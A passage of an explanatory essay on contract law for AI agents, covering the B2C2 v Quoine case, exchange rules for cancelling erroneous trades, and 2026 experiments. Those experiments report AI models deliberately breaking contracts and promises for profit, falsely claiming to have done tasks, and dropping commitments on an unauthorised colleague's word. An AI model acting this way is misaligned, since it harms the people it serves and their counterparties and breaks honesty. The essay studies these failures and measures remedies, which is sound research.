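B2C2 then asked for an interim payment, a payment towards damages before the court has settled the full amount. It sought $4.19 million, including interest, based on average prices on 20 April 2017. Quoine used the prices that day most favourable to itself and still arrived at $3.71 million before interest. In September 2019 the Singapore International Commercial Court set the sum at $4 million. The money went into court instead of to B2C2, because the appeal was still to come and B2C2 had no assets in Singapore from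 which Quoine could recover it.

The judge postponed two questions until after the appeal. The first was whether B2C2 could claim the profits it might have made by trading with the Bitcoin after April 2017. The second was whether Quoine could rely on a clause that limited its liability "for any cause whatsoever" to the fees B2C2 had paid, which would have reduced the damages to almost nothing. B2C2 argued that the clause did not cover Quoine's own breaches and that legislation on unfair contract terms made it unenforceable.

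Quoine lost the contract appeal in February 2020, but no final award or settlement appears to be public, so it is unclear whether B2C2 recovered anything for the later rise in Bitcoin's price. The $4 million is a good guide only to what the Bitcoin was worth on the day of the breach.

The judge awarded B2C2 about 640,000 Singapore dollars in costs for the trial and preparation, plus about £53,000 for its expert. Much of the work concerned B2C2's confidential code, which Quoine's expert had to inspect in Lisbon, and Boonen's reasons for writing it as he did. A seller facing a $51,000 loss in the $4 deal could not sensibly pay for such an inquiry, so the majority's test may be of little use in small disputes, even where the seller would win.

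### The failed trust claim

B2C2 had also argued that Quoine held the Bitcoin on trust, meaning Quoine was looking after property that really belonged to B2C2. Thorley agreed, mainly because Quoine kept customers' cryptocurrency separate from its own. The Court of Appeal unanimously reversed this finding.

The appeal judges held that keeping assets separate does not by itself show an intention to create a trust. Quoine's practice also looked more like banking. Its database recorded what it owed each customer, but the amount in its wallet did not have to match, and Quoine bought more if it was short. Its risk statement warned customers that they might lose their assets if Quoine went bankrupt, whereas a trust would normally protect those assets. The judges did not decide whether Bitcoin can be held in trust.

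The appeal left B2C2 with only its claim in contract, and losing the trust claim may have cost it a good deal. A customer whose assets are held in trust usually ranks ahead of a bankrupt exchange's other creditors. Courts can also assess compensation for breach of trust with hindsight, which might have let B2C2 claim some of the rise in Bitcoin's price without an order for specific performance.

### Applying the rule to AI agents

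The majority confined its rule to deterministic programs. Thorley had expected the law to develop as new disputes arose, particularly over AI that might be said to have "a mind of its own". Mance wanted a rule that would work for both algorithms and AI.

The word "deterministic" is slightly misleading here, because engineers can sometimes set up an AI model to give the same output every time it receives the same input, and that would not help a court much. It mattered to the majority that Boonen had chosen the price of 10 Bitcoin himself and that his program could not develop its own responses, whereas nobody chose the price of $4 for a chair.

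It is also less clear whose knowledge should count. The provider's engineers may have trained the model without any thought of furniture. The majority referred to the knowledge of "the person running the algorithm" as well as the programmer's, which points towards the principal. In the trial judgment, Thorley thought the relevant knowledge for a kitchen blender was that of the person who put in the ingredients, but for a robot or trading software it was the programmer's. A company that tells an AI agent what to buy, and on what terms, seems closer to the person using the blender, so this comparison also points towards the principal.

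Suppose a Singapore court applied the majority's test to the buyer in the $4 deal. The test would work well if the buyer had told its agent to look for obvious pricing errors and accept them immediately, because the buyer would have expected sellers to make mistakes and meant to profit from them. But if the buyer had only told its agent to get 1,000 chairs for no more than $45 each, nobody at the company would have had mistakes in mind. The seller would then struggle to prove the necessary knowledge and might have to deliver at $4. Low and Mik's worry about immunity is more serious here than it was for B2C2, because people who use AI agents decide even less in advance.

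The seller could argue more easily than Quoine that the mistake concerned a term of the contract, because its agent offered the wrong price. The buyer might reply that a company that lets software choose its prices has accepted whatever price the software chooses. The majority held the borrowers to that sort of bargain, but partly because both programs had worked as intended, whereas an agent that offers $55 chairs for $4 has not.

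Mance's test, like article 8 of the UNCITRAL Model Law, would probably release the seller either way, since anyone who knew the market would recognise $4 as an error. This seems the better approach for AI agents because it depends on the price and the market, which a court can examine, rather than on finding a person who foresaw the deal.

AI agents may also leave evidence that Boonen's program did not, because many of them write out their reasoning before they act. The buyer's log might show that the agent identified $4 as a probable pricing error and decided to accept before the seller corrected it. If no person read the log until after the sale, it would seem not to count under the majority's test. A court that applied agency law to software might attribute the information to the buyer, as the Singapore judges attributed a brother's knowledge to one of the printer buyers. A court that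 treated the agent as a tool would find this harder, but it could still ask why a company with such a warning in its records should keep the chairs.

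## How exchanges cancel erroneous trades

Exchanges have dealt with mistyped orders and faulty software for years, and many have rules that let an official cancel the resulting trades. Traders accept these rules as a condition of trading. In the United States, the decision to cancel depends mostly on how far the price was from the market, so nobody has to establish what a programmer was thinking. Quoine's terms gave it no power to cancel erroneous trades, so its reversal of B2C2's trades was a breach.

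### The American rules

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that supervises American brokers, reviews off-exchange trades in listed shares. The exchanges review their own trades under similar rules. Under FINRA's *11892. Clearly Erroneous Transactions in Exchange-Listed Securities*, a trade is "clearly erroneous" if its price differs from a reference price by at least a fixed percentage. The reference price is normally the consolidated last sale, the latest price on any American market just before the disputed trade.

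| Reference price or type of event | Threshold, 9:30 a.m. to 4 p.m. | Threshold at other times |
|---|---|---|
| Up to $25 | 10% | 20% |
| Over $25 and up to $50 | 5% | 10% |
| Over $50 | 3% | 6% |
| 5 to 19 securities within five minutes | 10% | 10% |
| 20 or more securities within five minutes | 30% | 30% |

If a share last sold at $40 and someone sells it in the evening for $36 or less, the sale meets the threshold.

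The daytime percentages now apply mainly to the few shares outside Limit Up-Limit Down, a system meant to stop trades outside price bands set around each share's recent price. In SEC (2022), a filing published by the US Securities and Exchange Commission, one exchange argued that the bands already gave similar protection, so daytime reviews could be limited. An officer can still cancel a daytime trade if, for example, the bands were unavailable or a broker's technical fault caused a trade outside them. The broker must certify that the fault was genuine.

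A firm that wants an exchange to cancel a trade must ask within minutes of the trade. It must give the price, the number of shares and a factual basis for calling the trade an error. According to rule text that one exchange filed with the SEC, the exchange generally notifies the other side within 30 minutes. It can then give both sides another 30 minutes to send supporting documents.

FINRA's officers can also act without a request, generally within 30 minutes of learning of a trade and always before trading starts the next day. They can consider other circumstances, such as a system malfunction or news about the company, unless the event affects five or more securities. The list of factors does not include what either trader knew or intended. A trader who disagrees with a ruling can appeal to a FINRA committee, as FINRA's *Regulatory Notice 10-04* explains, unless FINRA made the ruling jointly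 with an exchange.

Cancellation works much like rescission, and nobody pays damages. It also applies even to a party who acted in good faith. Under a price threshold, a Digilandmall customer who honestly believed $66 was a clearance price would lose the printer just as the six friends did.

### The flash crash

On May 6, 2010, American share prices plunged and recovered within minutes, in what traders call the flash crash. According to Bloomberg Law's *Clearly Erroneous Trades, Circuit Breakers, and Related Developments*, the exchanges later voided 20,761 trades in 326 securities, all at prices at least 60% away from the reference price.

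A cutoff like this can be harsh on a trader who has already resold the shares. Suppose a share's reference price is $40. A trader buys 1,000 shares at $15 during the crash and sells them at $30 a few minutes later, expecting a profit of $15,000. The exchange cancels the purchase because it was 62.5% below the reference price, but the sale stands because it was only 25% below. The trader has now sold 1,000 shares it doesn't own, and if it has to buy them at $40, it loses $10,000. If it had paid $17 a share, both trades would have stood and it would have made $13,000.

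In June 2010 FINRA proposed replacing its provision on alternative reference prices with a specific one for events involving 20 or more securities (SEC (2010)). The reforms that followed also gave FINRA less room to depart from its numerical standards, according to FindKnowDo's *FINRA Proposes to Finalize Clearly Erroneous Transactions Rule*. Traders now know in advance that the threshold for these large events is 30%, but they still cannot calculate the cut-off price during a crash, because FINRA and the exchanges choose afterwards which earlier moment to take the reference price from.

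### Knight Capital

Knight Capital was a broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in listed American shares. In July 2012 one of its technicians failed to copy new code to one of eight servers, and nobody checked the work. When trading opened on August 1, orders meant for the new code reached that server and started an old function, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. The function no longer tracked how many shares it had traded, so it kept sending orders.

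According to the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), Knight's system turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks within 45 minutes. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it did not want and had sold short about $3.15 billion of others. It lost more than $460 million.

Knight wanted to cancel many of the trades, but the SEC held to the rules it had introduced after the flash crash, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Better Markets' *Please Tell the Regulators That There Was A Wall St Created Financial* (2012). City A.M.'s *Technical glitch forces NYSE to cancel trades* reported that the New York Stock Exchange found irregular trading in 140 stocks and cancelled trades in six. The price of one stock, Wizzard Software, had jumped from $3.50 to $14.76.

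Most of Knight's trades probably stood because their prices were not extreme enough. The SEC found that in 37 stocks the price moved by more than 10% while Knight accounted for over half the trading, but the threshold for canceling trades in an event affecting this many stocks is 30%. Knight traded far too much, about 397 million shares, but at mostly plausible prices. It lost an average of only a little over a dollar a share.

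A price threshold therefore does little about errors of quantity. If a buyer's AI agent orders 10,000 chairs instead of 1,000 at the going rate, an exchange applying the American rules would let the order stand, even though the order might bankrupt a small buyer.

Mary Schapiro, then chair of the SEC, saw no good reason to "socialize the losses" from Knight's mistakes, according to Financial Planning's *Schapiro*. The other traders kept their deals, while Knight's shareholders lost 70% of their equity and a group of other firms rescued the company. The SEC separately brought proceedings against Knight for lacking adequate controls on its orders.

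### Mizuho and the Tokyo Stock Exchange

On December 8, 2005, a trader at the brokerage Mizuho Securities meant to sell one share of J-Com, a Japanese telecoms company, for ¥610,000, but entered an order to sell 610,000 shares for ¥1 each. That was more shares than J-Com had issued. The trader noticed within minutes and tried to cancel, but a fault in the Tokyo Stock Exchange's software blocked the cancellation.

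Mizuho could not deliver shares that did not exist, so it had to pay ¥912,000 a share to get out of the sales, according to Euromoney's *Japan*, and lost more than ¥40 billion. It then sued the exchange for ¥41.5 billion.

In December 2009 the Tokyo District Court awarded Mizuho about ¥10.7 billion and held that the exchange was more to blame (The Japan Times, 2009). The exchange paid ¥13.2 billion that month, including late-payment charges, to avoid enforcement while the appeals continued (Mondo Visione, *Notice Regarding Judgment in Litigation Against Tokyo Stock Exchange, Inc*, 2013). The case ended in September 2015, when the Supreme Court rejected both sides' appeals (Mizuho Securities, *The Conclusion of our lawsuit against Tokyo Stock Exchange, Inc*, 2015).

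Mizuho received about a quarter of what it had claimed, although the District Court thought the exchange was more to blame than Mizuho. The judges must therefore have excluded much of the loss. The case is evidence that an exchange that offers a way to cancel orders may have to pay damages if it does not work, even when someone else made the original mistake.

### The nickel trades

Early on March 8, 2022, the price of nickel for delivery in three months more than doubled on the London Metal Exchange (LME), from about $48,000 a tonne to a peak of $101,365. Some traders who had promised to sell nickel at lower prices were buying it back at almost any price to limit their losses. The exchange suspended trading at 8:15 a.m. and shortly after noon cancelled every nickel trade made since midnight. The cancelled trades were worth about $12 billion, according to the High Court in *Elliott Associates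 LP Ors. v. The London Metal Exchange Anor* (2023).

These trades were not errors. LME staff had switched off the exchange's price bands at about 4:49 a.m., after finding that traders intended to deal at prices beyond them. The LME's rule for errors lets it cancel a trade if the other side agrees or a published policy allows it, but here the LME relied on a separate power to cancel trades where it "considers it appropriate". Both sides in the litigation accepted that this power was for exceptional cases only.

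The LME was worried about its clearing house, a sister company that becomes the buyer to every seller and the seller to every buyer. The clearing house collects deposits, called margin, to protect itself against defaults, and these rise as prices move. At that morning's prices, it would have had to collect another $19.75 billion. The Court of Appeal's *Elliott Associates LP & Anor v The London Metal Exchange & Anor* (2024) records that the LME expected at least five of its members to default.

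The executives considered four options:

- They could let the trades stand and collect margin at the new prices, which risked a chain of defaults.
- They could let the trades stand but calculate margin from the previous day's closing price, which would have left the clearing house short of cover.
- They could adjust the prices, which would have forced traders into bargains they had never made.
- They could cancel the trades, which is what Matthew Chamberlain, the chief executive, decided to do.

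Elliott, an investment fund, had bought options to buy nickel at $23,000 to $27,000 a tonne, so it could sell at a large profit that morning. It said the cancellation had cost it $456 million, and the trading firm Jane Street claimed $15 million. A British statute protects exchanges from damages claims over their regulatory work unless they act in bad faith or breach human rights, so the two firms could not simply sue for breach. They argued instead that the LME had unlawfully taken their property, meaning their rights under the trades.

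They lost in the High Court, and Elliott lost again in the Court of Appeal, which held that Elliott's rights had always been subject to the LME's power to cancel. Using that power lawfully therefore took nothing from Elliott, whose rights had proved less valuable than it had hoped. The High Court had explained that the LME's rules are not legislation and bind traders only by agreement. Elliott was not a member of the LME, but members must write its rules into their contracts with clients.

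The Supreme Court refused permission for a further appeal in January 2025, and three other groups of traders then dropped their claims (LME's *Judicial review*). Two months later the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the British regulator, fined the LME £9,245,900 (FCA's *Final Notice*, 2025). *UK watchdog fines London Metal Exchange over handling of 2022 nickel crisis* reported that only junior staff had been on duty while the price was soaring. None of the fine went to the traders who had lost their profits.

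The case shows that judges will uphold a very broad power to cancel trades if traders have agreed to it. It is weaker evidence that cancelling was the best decision, because the judges were reviewing whether the LME had acted lawfully, although they also thought it was right to reject the second option. Traders had no percentage from which to work out that their trades were at risk, but the Court of Appeal thought Elliott should have realised the danger anyway, given the extraordinary prices.

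### The objection to cancelling trades

Critics object that cancellation rewards careless traders and harms people who relied on their trades. The first objection is partly right, because exchanges cancel only trades whose pricing error exceeds a threshold. Someone who accidentally sells a $40 share for $39 bears the loss, while someone who sells it for $4 gets the share back. But the rules are narrow enough that careless traders often lose heavily anyway, as Knight did. A buyer at $4 also has less reason to complain, since they should have suspected a mistake from the price alone.

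The objection that cancellation harms traders who hedged is harder to answer. A trader who buys shares and immediately sells them elsewhere can be left with only one of the two trades if the other is cancelled, as in the flash crash example. The usual reply is that known thresholds and quick decisions limit the damage, because traders can see which trades are at risk and soon learn whether they will stand. FINRA also generally follows the exchanges' decisions on related trades, so those trades are less likely to be cancelled in one place and stand in another.

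This reply works better for people than for software. B2C2's program was offsetting its trades within moments, so even a decision within 30 minutes would have come too late to protect it. Price bands are a better answer because they block a bad trade before anyone can rely on it. The LME's bands also suit AI agents because a trade outside them can still go ahead once the traders confirm that they mean it. A furniture marketplace with the same rule could hold the $4 offer until a person at the seller's company had confirmed the price.

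### Rules for AI agents trading outside an exchange

A similar system for AI agents that trade outside an exchange would need a reference price, a common set of rules and somebody to apply them.

The reference price is easy to find for a listed share, because every share of the same class is identical and brokers report each sale. Chairs differ in design, material and condition, and a thousand usually cost less per chair than one. A marketplace could use the average of recent sales of the same model in similar quantities, if there were enough of them. It would have no such sales to use for an antique set. According to the Court of Appeal, even nickel had no usable market price on the morning of March 8.

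The choice of threshold matters as well. Suppose similar chairs were already selling for $55 on the day the agents made their deals. Three of the percentages that American markets have used would give these results:

| Threshold | Cancels sales at or below | Resold deal ($40) | $34 deal | $4 deal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | $53.35 | Cancelled | Cancelled | Cancelled |
| 30% | $38.50 | Stands | Cancelled | Cancelled |
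| 60% | $22.00 | Stands | Stands | Cancelled |

The 3% threshold suits a busy stock market but would cancel ordinary bargains in furniture. A 30% threshold would let the seller out of the $34 deal, although the buyer did nothing wrong. The 60% threshold gives the same results as article 8 of the UNCITRAL Model Law, without any argument about what the buyer ought to have known. It would probably be the best of the three for chairs, though a marketplace would need data on its own prices to set a sensible figure.

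The rules also have to bind both sides, which private companies can arrange by contract. For example, the *Clearly Erroneous Trade Policy* of Coda Markets, a trading venue, adopts the standard reference price and thresholds. A marketplace could require every user to accept similar terms, and the UNCITRAL Model Law would generally give effect to them. Two AI agents that find each other by email have no such terms unless their principals have signed an agreement beforehand.

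Finally, someone must be able to see the deal, decide quickly and reverse the payment. An online marketplace could do this, but it might have its own interests in the outcome. Quoine traded on its own exchange, and Elliott accused the LME of protecting its members, though the judges rejected that accusation. A furniture marketplace would also lack the LME's statutory protection from damages. If it cancelled a sale when its rules did not allow it to, it could be liable, as Quoine was.

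The marketplace would at least have more time to cancel a sale than a stock exchange has to cancel a trade, because chairs take days to arrive. Its deadline could be when the seller ships them. Similarly, FINRA cannot cancel some trades based on false information about a share once they reach their settlement date.

The buyer whose chairs were resold still wants them and has no complaint about the price, so cancelling trades doesn't help. Exchanges handle broken promises through a clearing house, which collects margin from traders. If chairs rose from $40 to $55, the clearing house would require the seller to deposit roughly the $15,000 difference on 1,000 chairs. If the seller then failed to deliver, the clearing house could use that money to compensate the buyer, who wouldn't have to sue. But the seller would still come out ahead if its agent sold the chairs to someone else for $60 each,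 since the resale would bring in an extra $20,000 and the seller would lose only the $15,000 deposit.

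## Experiments in which AI agents make and break agreements

The seller in the resold deal gained by breaking its contract, so it matters how often AI agents take such opportunities. In 2026, several research groups tested this by running simulations in which AI models made or performed agreements, and counted how often the models broke them.

### A simulated catering contract

The fullest test is ContractSim, a simulated supply business that Sajja and Zimmermann built. A customer with $200 wants at least one pizza, one pasta dish and one soup in each of five production weeks. A caterer makes them from mozzarella, basil and tomatoes. The game lasts 11 weeks, alternating between payment and production, and begins and ends with a payment. In the harder versions, ingredient prices vary, part of an order may fail to arrive, and stock spoils. Only the caterer sees these problems. Once the two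 sides have a contract, they cannot talk or renegotiate.

The researchers tested negotiation and performance separately. For negotiation, they paired Claude Opus 5, Gemini 3.6 Flash and GPT-5.6 Sol with each other and with copies of themselves. The agents reached a deal in 159 of 162 attempts, but about 15% of the time they accepted one that left them worse off than no deal. In 23% of the contracts, even an honest caterer who planned well had less than a 95% chance of performing, and the agents didn't include terms for what would happen if a delivery fell short.

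For performance, the researchers generated 180 contracts and presented each one to a model as a contract it had already negotiated. The model then played the customer or the caterer against one of three programs:

- The rational complier always keeps the contract, and earns as much as it can while doing so.
- The rational exploiter ignores the contract. In this game that means paying nothing or delivering nothing.
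- The rational conditional complier keeps the contract until the other side breaks it, and then stops performing.

For the complier, the researchers used this definition:

complier's plan = the plan with the highest expected payoff among those that keep the contract with a probability of at least 95%.

The 5% allowance is there because even a careful caterer can run out of basil. The conditional complier fell short in 2.8% of its games as caterer. The programs also provide a benchmark for what a competent and honest player would earn.

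### How often the agents broke the contract

The most informative games are against the conditional complier, which cooperates but doesn't let itself be exploited. This table shows how often each model broke the contract first and how many of those breaches looked deliberate.

| Model | As customer, broke the contract first | Deliberate | As caterer, broke the contract first | Deliberate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
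| Claude Opus 5 | 27% | 90% | 42% | 89% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 44% | 96% | 16% | 28% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 90% | 95% | 29% | 50% |
| Average | 54% | 94% | 29% | 56% |

As a customer, GPT-5.6 Sol typically paid until all the food had arrived, then withheld the last payment. The game ended there, so the caterer could not respond. A customer's payoff is the money it has left plus the value it places on the food. GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 366, against 344 for the honest program. Without its gains from the weeks when it broke the contract, it would have scored 336, so it beat the honest program by defecting, not by planning well. A customer program that never paid ended with its original $200 because the caterer stopped delivering. The caterer's ability to stop work protected every payment except the last.

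In an ordinary sale, a buyer's failure to make the last payment is among the easiest breaches to remedy, since the seller only has to sue for a known sum. The caterers' breaches are more like the resold deal. In one game, Claude Opus 5 delivered as promised until the remaining payments no longer covered its ingredient costs. It then stopped, having written that losing those payments would be cheaper than delivering.

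Difficulty does not explain the defections. The researchers varied a good planner's chance of keeping the contract from 55% to 95%, and the models defected about as often throughout. Adding terms that resemble legal remedies did not help either. These included a reduced payment after a short delivery, a later delivery of the missing food, and substitute dishes. Such terms mostly help a caterer that has trouble delivering, though, and do nothing about a customer that withholds the last payment.

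The figures for deliberate breaches are less reliable than the counts of breaches. Another model, Claude Opus 5.5, read the reasoning each agent wrote in the week it first broke the contract and, in a single pass, classed the breach as deliberate, a planning failure or a misreading of the terms. For 63 of GPT-5.6 Sol's breaches as customer, there was no usable reasoning. Most of Gemini's breaches as caterer were planning failures. The cause of a breach would matter little to damages under the common law, but in Germany a log recording a plan to breach could undermine a seller's defence that it was not at fault.

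When the other side broke the contract first, the models retaliated by stopping their own performance in roughly 90% to 100% of games. That was sensible against an exploiter that had delivered nothing. But the law usually lets a party end a contract only for a serious breach, so an agent that stopped paying because one soup was missing might put its own principal in breach.

### Telling agents not to break contracts

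The original prompts told the models to maximise their profit or payoff and did not mention whether they could break the contract. The researchers then repeated the games with extra instructions. One was to "Avoid unilaterally violating the contract" and to plan ahead so that the agent would not be forced to. Another was that the agent was in a repeated game and might lose future contracts with the same counterparty if it violated this one. With this guidance, the models broke the contract first in only 2.8% to 13.1% of games.

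With both instructions, models playing the customer earned about as much as the honest program, except for Gemini, which earned more because it still defected. Models playing the caterer earned substantially less than the honest program. Since that program kept the same contracts, the caterers seem to have earned less because they planned poorly, a problem that breaking the contract had previously hidden.

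No second game followed, so the threat of losing future business existed only in the prompt. The result is therefore good evidence that a principal can reduce breaches by writing better instructions, but weaker evidence about how real reputations would affect them.

The rates also depended on the scenario. The researchers reran one of the harder versions, originally a catering contract, as a hotel-cleaning contract with sums 100 times larger and as a contract for hosting AI models with sums 1,000 times larger. The rules stayed the same. Across both roles and all three opponents, Claude Opus 5 broke the contract first in 32% of the catering games, 44% of the cleaning games and 57% of the hosting games, while Gemini's rate barely changed. It is unclear whether the larger sums or the different wording raised Claude's rate, so none of these rates should be applied directly to other contracts,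 such as a sale of chairs.

### Promises with nothing behind them

In *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested public announcements that nobody enforces, a weaker commitment than the written contract in ContractSim. They used six standard games from economics. Before each game, the prompt gave the model its own announced action and those of the other players. The model then chose its real action in private.

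In one of the games, each of three players has five tokens and can put some of them into a common pool. The pool grows by half, and the players share it equally. If all three announce that they will put in five tokens but one puts in none, that player ends up with 2.5 more tokens than if everyone had contributed as announced, and each of the others ends up with 2.5 fewer.

On average, the nine models broke their promises in 56.6% of scenarios. Qwen3-30B did so least often, at 29.4%, and Gemini 3 Flash most often, at 68.2%. The other seven (Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, GPT-5-nano, DeepSeek-v3.2, Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen3-235B) were between 54% and 67%.

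Some broken promises harmed nobody. In a game about fishing a shared lake, models often caught fewer fish than they had announced, which kept the fish stock from collapsing. Nobody would have reason to sue over such a breach. Models broke their promises 72.9% of the time when they could gain without harming the group, but only 38.4% of the time when their gain came at the group's expense. The 38.4% figure is therefore a better guide to harmful promise-breaking than the headline average.

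The design probably raised the rates of promise-breaking, because the researchers assigned the promises, told the models to maximise their payouts, imposed no penalty for breaking them and had the models play each game once. They argue that a model that breaks a promise somebody else chose for it would probably break its own. That is plausible but untested, and a model that chose its own promises might pick ones worth keeping.

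Shi and colleagues also had GPT-5.1 read the explanations for 20,428 broken promises. For most models, most explanations did not acknowledge breaking a promise, which looks very different from the deliberate breaches in ContractSim. But the prompt asked only for an action and brief reasoning, and a short explanation can easily omit a factor in the choice. A buyer who demands the seller's logs after a breach may have the same difficulty, since a log that doesn't mention the first contract proves little about why the agent sold the chairs again.

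### Promises with automatic enforcement

*Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (Wyse, Bustos and colleagues, 2026) compared promises with and without enforcement. In its game, CT-Bench, two players cross a small board of red and blue squares. One player starts with 14 red chips and the other with 14 blue, and each step uses a chip of the square's colour. A player scores 20 points for reaching the far corner and five for each chip left over. On some boards neither player can finish without the other's chips. Each can promise to supply chips for some of the other's steps later, but when the time comes may refuse or have run out.

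Without enforcement, the players failed to honour 32% of these promises. The rate was 1% for Claude Haiku 4.5, 13% for Llama Maverick, 23% for GPT-4.1, 39% for Qwen-3-235B, 53% for Llama Scout and 94% for Qwen-3-30B. All six models date from 2025. Each played only against itself, so the game doesn't show how an honest agent would fare against a dishonest one.

The researchers then let the players negotiate a contract before the game. The results for boards on which each player needed the other were:

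| Arrangement | When the promise falls due | Both players finished |
|---|---|---|
| Promise only | The player pays or refuses | 61% |
| Contract as a list of squares | The program moves the chip automatically, and a player who has none left scores zero for the game | 79% |
| Contract in ordinary language | A judge model reads the whole negotiation and decides whether it covers the move | 46% |

Automatic transfers raised the players' combined score from 77% to 89% of the maximum across all boards. On boards where only one player could finish alone, the weaker player's score rose by 68%, while the stronger player's score did not rise significantly.

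The ordinary-language contracts did worse than unenforced promises, although they covered about as many squares as the lists did. On average, both kinds of contract covered slightly too few squares for the players to finish, so they still needed to trade during the game. Players with an ordinary-language contract offered and accepted fewer trades, often saying that their contract was already sufficient. The problem was that the agents treated an incomplete contract as complete, and an enforcement system cannot supply terms that nobody agreed on.

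In another version, the players negotiated payments of up to 20 points, which the program transferred when a player finished. On the unequal boards, 39% of games (74% with the Qwen models) produced a contract under which only one player would receive points, and the program enforced it against the other player.

Automatic transfer is a little like specific performance, except that no one has to ask a court for it. It works because the program controls the chips. A marketplace could do the same with a buyer's deposit, but no program can deliver 1,000 chairs that a warehouse has already shipped to somebody else. The penalty of a zero score is also much harsher than ordinary damages.

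### Simulated breaches without a court

In ContractSim, a caterer that stops delivering loses only the later payments. A court would change that incentive. Suppose the customer has $20 left to pay, the remaining ingredients cost $30, and the food is worth $40 to the customer. The caterer saves $10 by stopping. If a court awarded expectation damages, the caterer would owe $20, the $40 value of the food less the $20 the customer no longer has to pay. Delivering at a $10 loss would then be cheaper. The same software, still instructed to maximise profit, might therefore keep the contract, unless it predicted that customers would rarely sue over $20.

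None of the experiments gave an agent the prospect of paying damages, so they cannot predict how often AI agents will breach contracts in commerce or which remedy would deter them best. They are better evidence that current models, when told to pursue profit, will often break an agreement if doing so is profitable and nothing stops them.

These results could matter in a German lawsuit over a seller's fault. A seller that told its agent to maximise profit and said nothing about keeping contracts could hardly argue that the resale was unforeseeable. A seller that had forbidden breaches and monitored the agent would have a better argument, since even the instructed models sometimes defected. That argument would not help if the court treated the software like an employee.

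None of these experiments reproduced the resold deal, in which an agent sells the same goods twice. The closest is *BazaarBench* (2026), a simulated consumer marketplace that checks agents' claims and actions against records of who owns each item and what the agents have already agreed to.

### Promises that an agent cannot keep

An agent can also break a promise without any incentive to do so. In *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard*, Yao, Zou and Hawkins (2026) had pairs of agents divide a limited stock of materials between their own projects. The agents exchanged a few messages and then ordered at the same time. If their combined orders exceeded the stock, both got nothing. Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Qwen 3.5 Flash could each find the best division when working alone with full information. Pairs of agents still ordered too much in 15.7% of rounds, partly because they lost track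 of what they had agreed earlier in the conversation.

Conflicting goals gave the agents a motive to overdraw, and they did so in 24.7% of rounds where their goals conflicted, compared with 6.9% where their goals were compatible. But both agents lost everything when they overdrew, so confusion explains the overdrafts better than greed does. Talking helped a great deal even though nothing enforced the agreements. When goals conflicted and the agents could not talk, about four rounds in five failed.

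Some promises are impossible to keep from the moment the agent makes them. *Empty Commitments* (Tang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a chatbot that offers to remind a user of something tomorrow, although it runs only when the user writes to it. The researchers tested 293 requests of this kind on four small open-weight models: Gemma 4 12B, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3.5 9B and Ministral 3 14B. When the models had no tools and no description of their set-up, they promised something they could not do in 37.2% of replies. In another 8.7%, they claimed to have done something they had not, such as setting a reminder.

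GPT-6.1 Sol failed in only 4.4% of its replies under the same conditions, and never claimed to have done something it had not. But GPT-6.1 Sol also judged all the replies, including its own. It tended to be too strict with the small models, and after comparing its verdicts with human ones, the researchers estimated that the small models' true failure rate was at least 31.5%.

They then tried three remedies on the small models. The changes below are in percentage points.

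| Remedy | Failures with no tools | Failures with a scheduling tool | Refusals of requests the model could have met, with a scheduling tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Describe the set-up to the model | −20.9 | −0.1 | +1.9 |
| Instruct it to use the right tool or decline | −40.6 | −4.4 | +8.8 |
| Check each reply and rewrite faulty ones | −42.5 | −12.5 | +0.8 |

Rewriting worked best, but it only replaces a false promise with an honest admission. The user still has no reminder.

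The chair seller's agent would do the equivalent if it told the first buyer it had set the chairs aside, although it had no access to the stock system, and later offered the same chairs to someone else. The buyer could claim for misrepresentation as well as breach, and would have good evidence of carelessness. Tang and colleagues point out that an operator can find such promises before any customer relies on them by comparing a single reply with the agent's tools.

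### Cancelling a promise on the wrong person's word

A seller's agent might also break a contract because it believes the buyer has released it. *Who May Release an Agent's Promise?* (Wei, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tests this in a simulated office chat. Alice asks an AI assistant to book a room once a meeting agenda is final, and the assistant agrees. Later, somebody says the room is no longer needed. Under the study's rule, only Alice, someone she has named, or someone the operator's policy authorises can cancel the promise.

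Several smaller models ignored valid cancellations. Qwen3.5-9B acknowledged Alice's own cancellation but still carried out the promise in 69% of runs. Larger models accepted invalid ones. When a colleague with no authority told them to cancel, Qwen3.8-27B dropped the promise in 89% of runs and GPT-6.1 Sol in 83%, mostly without asking Alice. Some promises were dropped through forgetting, particularly by Llama-3.1-8B, which dropped 64% of promises that nobody had cancelled. The test also included Gemma-4-12B and GPT-6 Luna.

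The researchers then added a paragraph stating who could cancel a request. This raised the share of episodes that GPT-6.1 Sol handled correctly from 50% to 81%, but smaller models still carried out cancelled promises. Giving the models a ledger for recording their promises largely solved that problem, except for Llama. Without the added paragraph, however, the ledger made models more likely to accept a cancellation from the wrong person, because they recorded it and then acted on it. The two remedies worked best together. GPT-6 Luna handled 49% of episodes correctly with the paragraph alone and 83% with both.

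Suppose a warehouse worker at the buyer's company writes to the seller's agent that the chairs are no longer needed, and the agent sells them to somebody else. The contract probably still binds the seller, because the buyer did nothing to suggest that a warehouse worker could cancel a $40,000 order. A purchasing manager with apparent authority can cancel the order even if a colleague placed it, because the chairs are owed to the company, not to the employee who ordered them. The researchers partly allowed for this by leaving most of the manager's cancellations out of their error rates unless a policy had settled the matter. A seller could avoid most of the uncertainty by having its agent confirm every cancellation with a named contact.

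### Deals that people honoured

In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), AI agents traded on behalf of real people. In December 2025 the company recruited 69 of its employees and gave each a budget of $100. Its model Claude interviewed them, mostly in under ten minutes, about what they wanted to buy and sell. Their agents then posted offers, haggled and closed deals over the company's chat system, without anyone approving them.

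The agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, or about $22 each, and the employees then met to exchange the goods. One employee's agent had bought him a snowboard identical to one he already owned. Another employee let her agent buy itself a present, and it chose 19 ping-pong balls for $3. Two other agents arranged for an employee to spend a day with a colleague's dog, and that day also took place. Anthropic does not mention anyone refusing to honour a deal.

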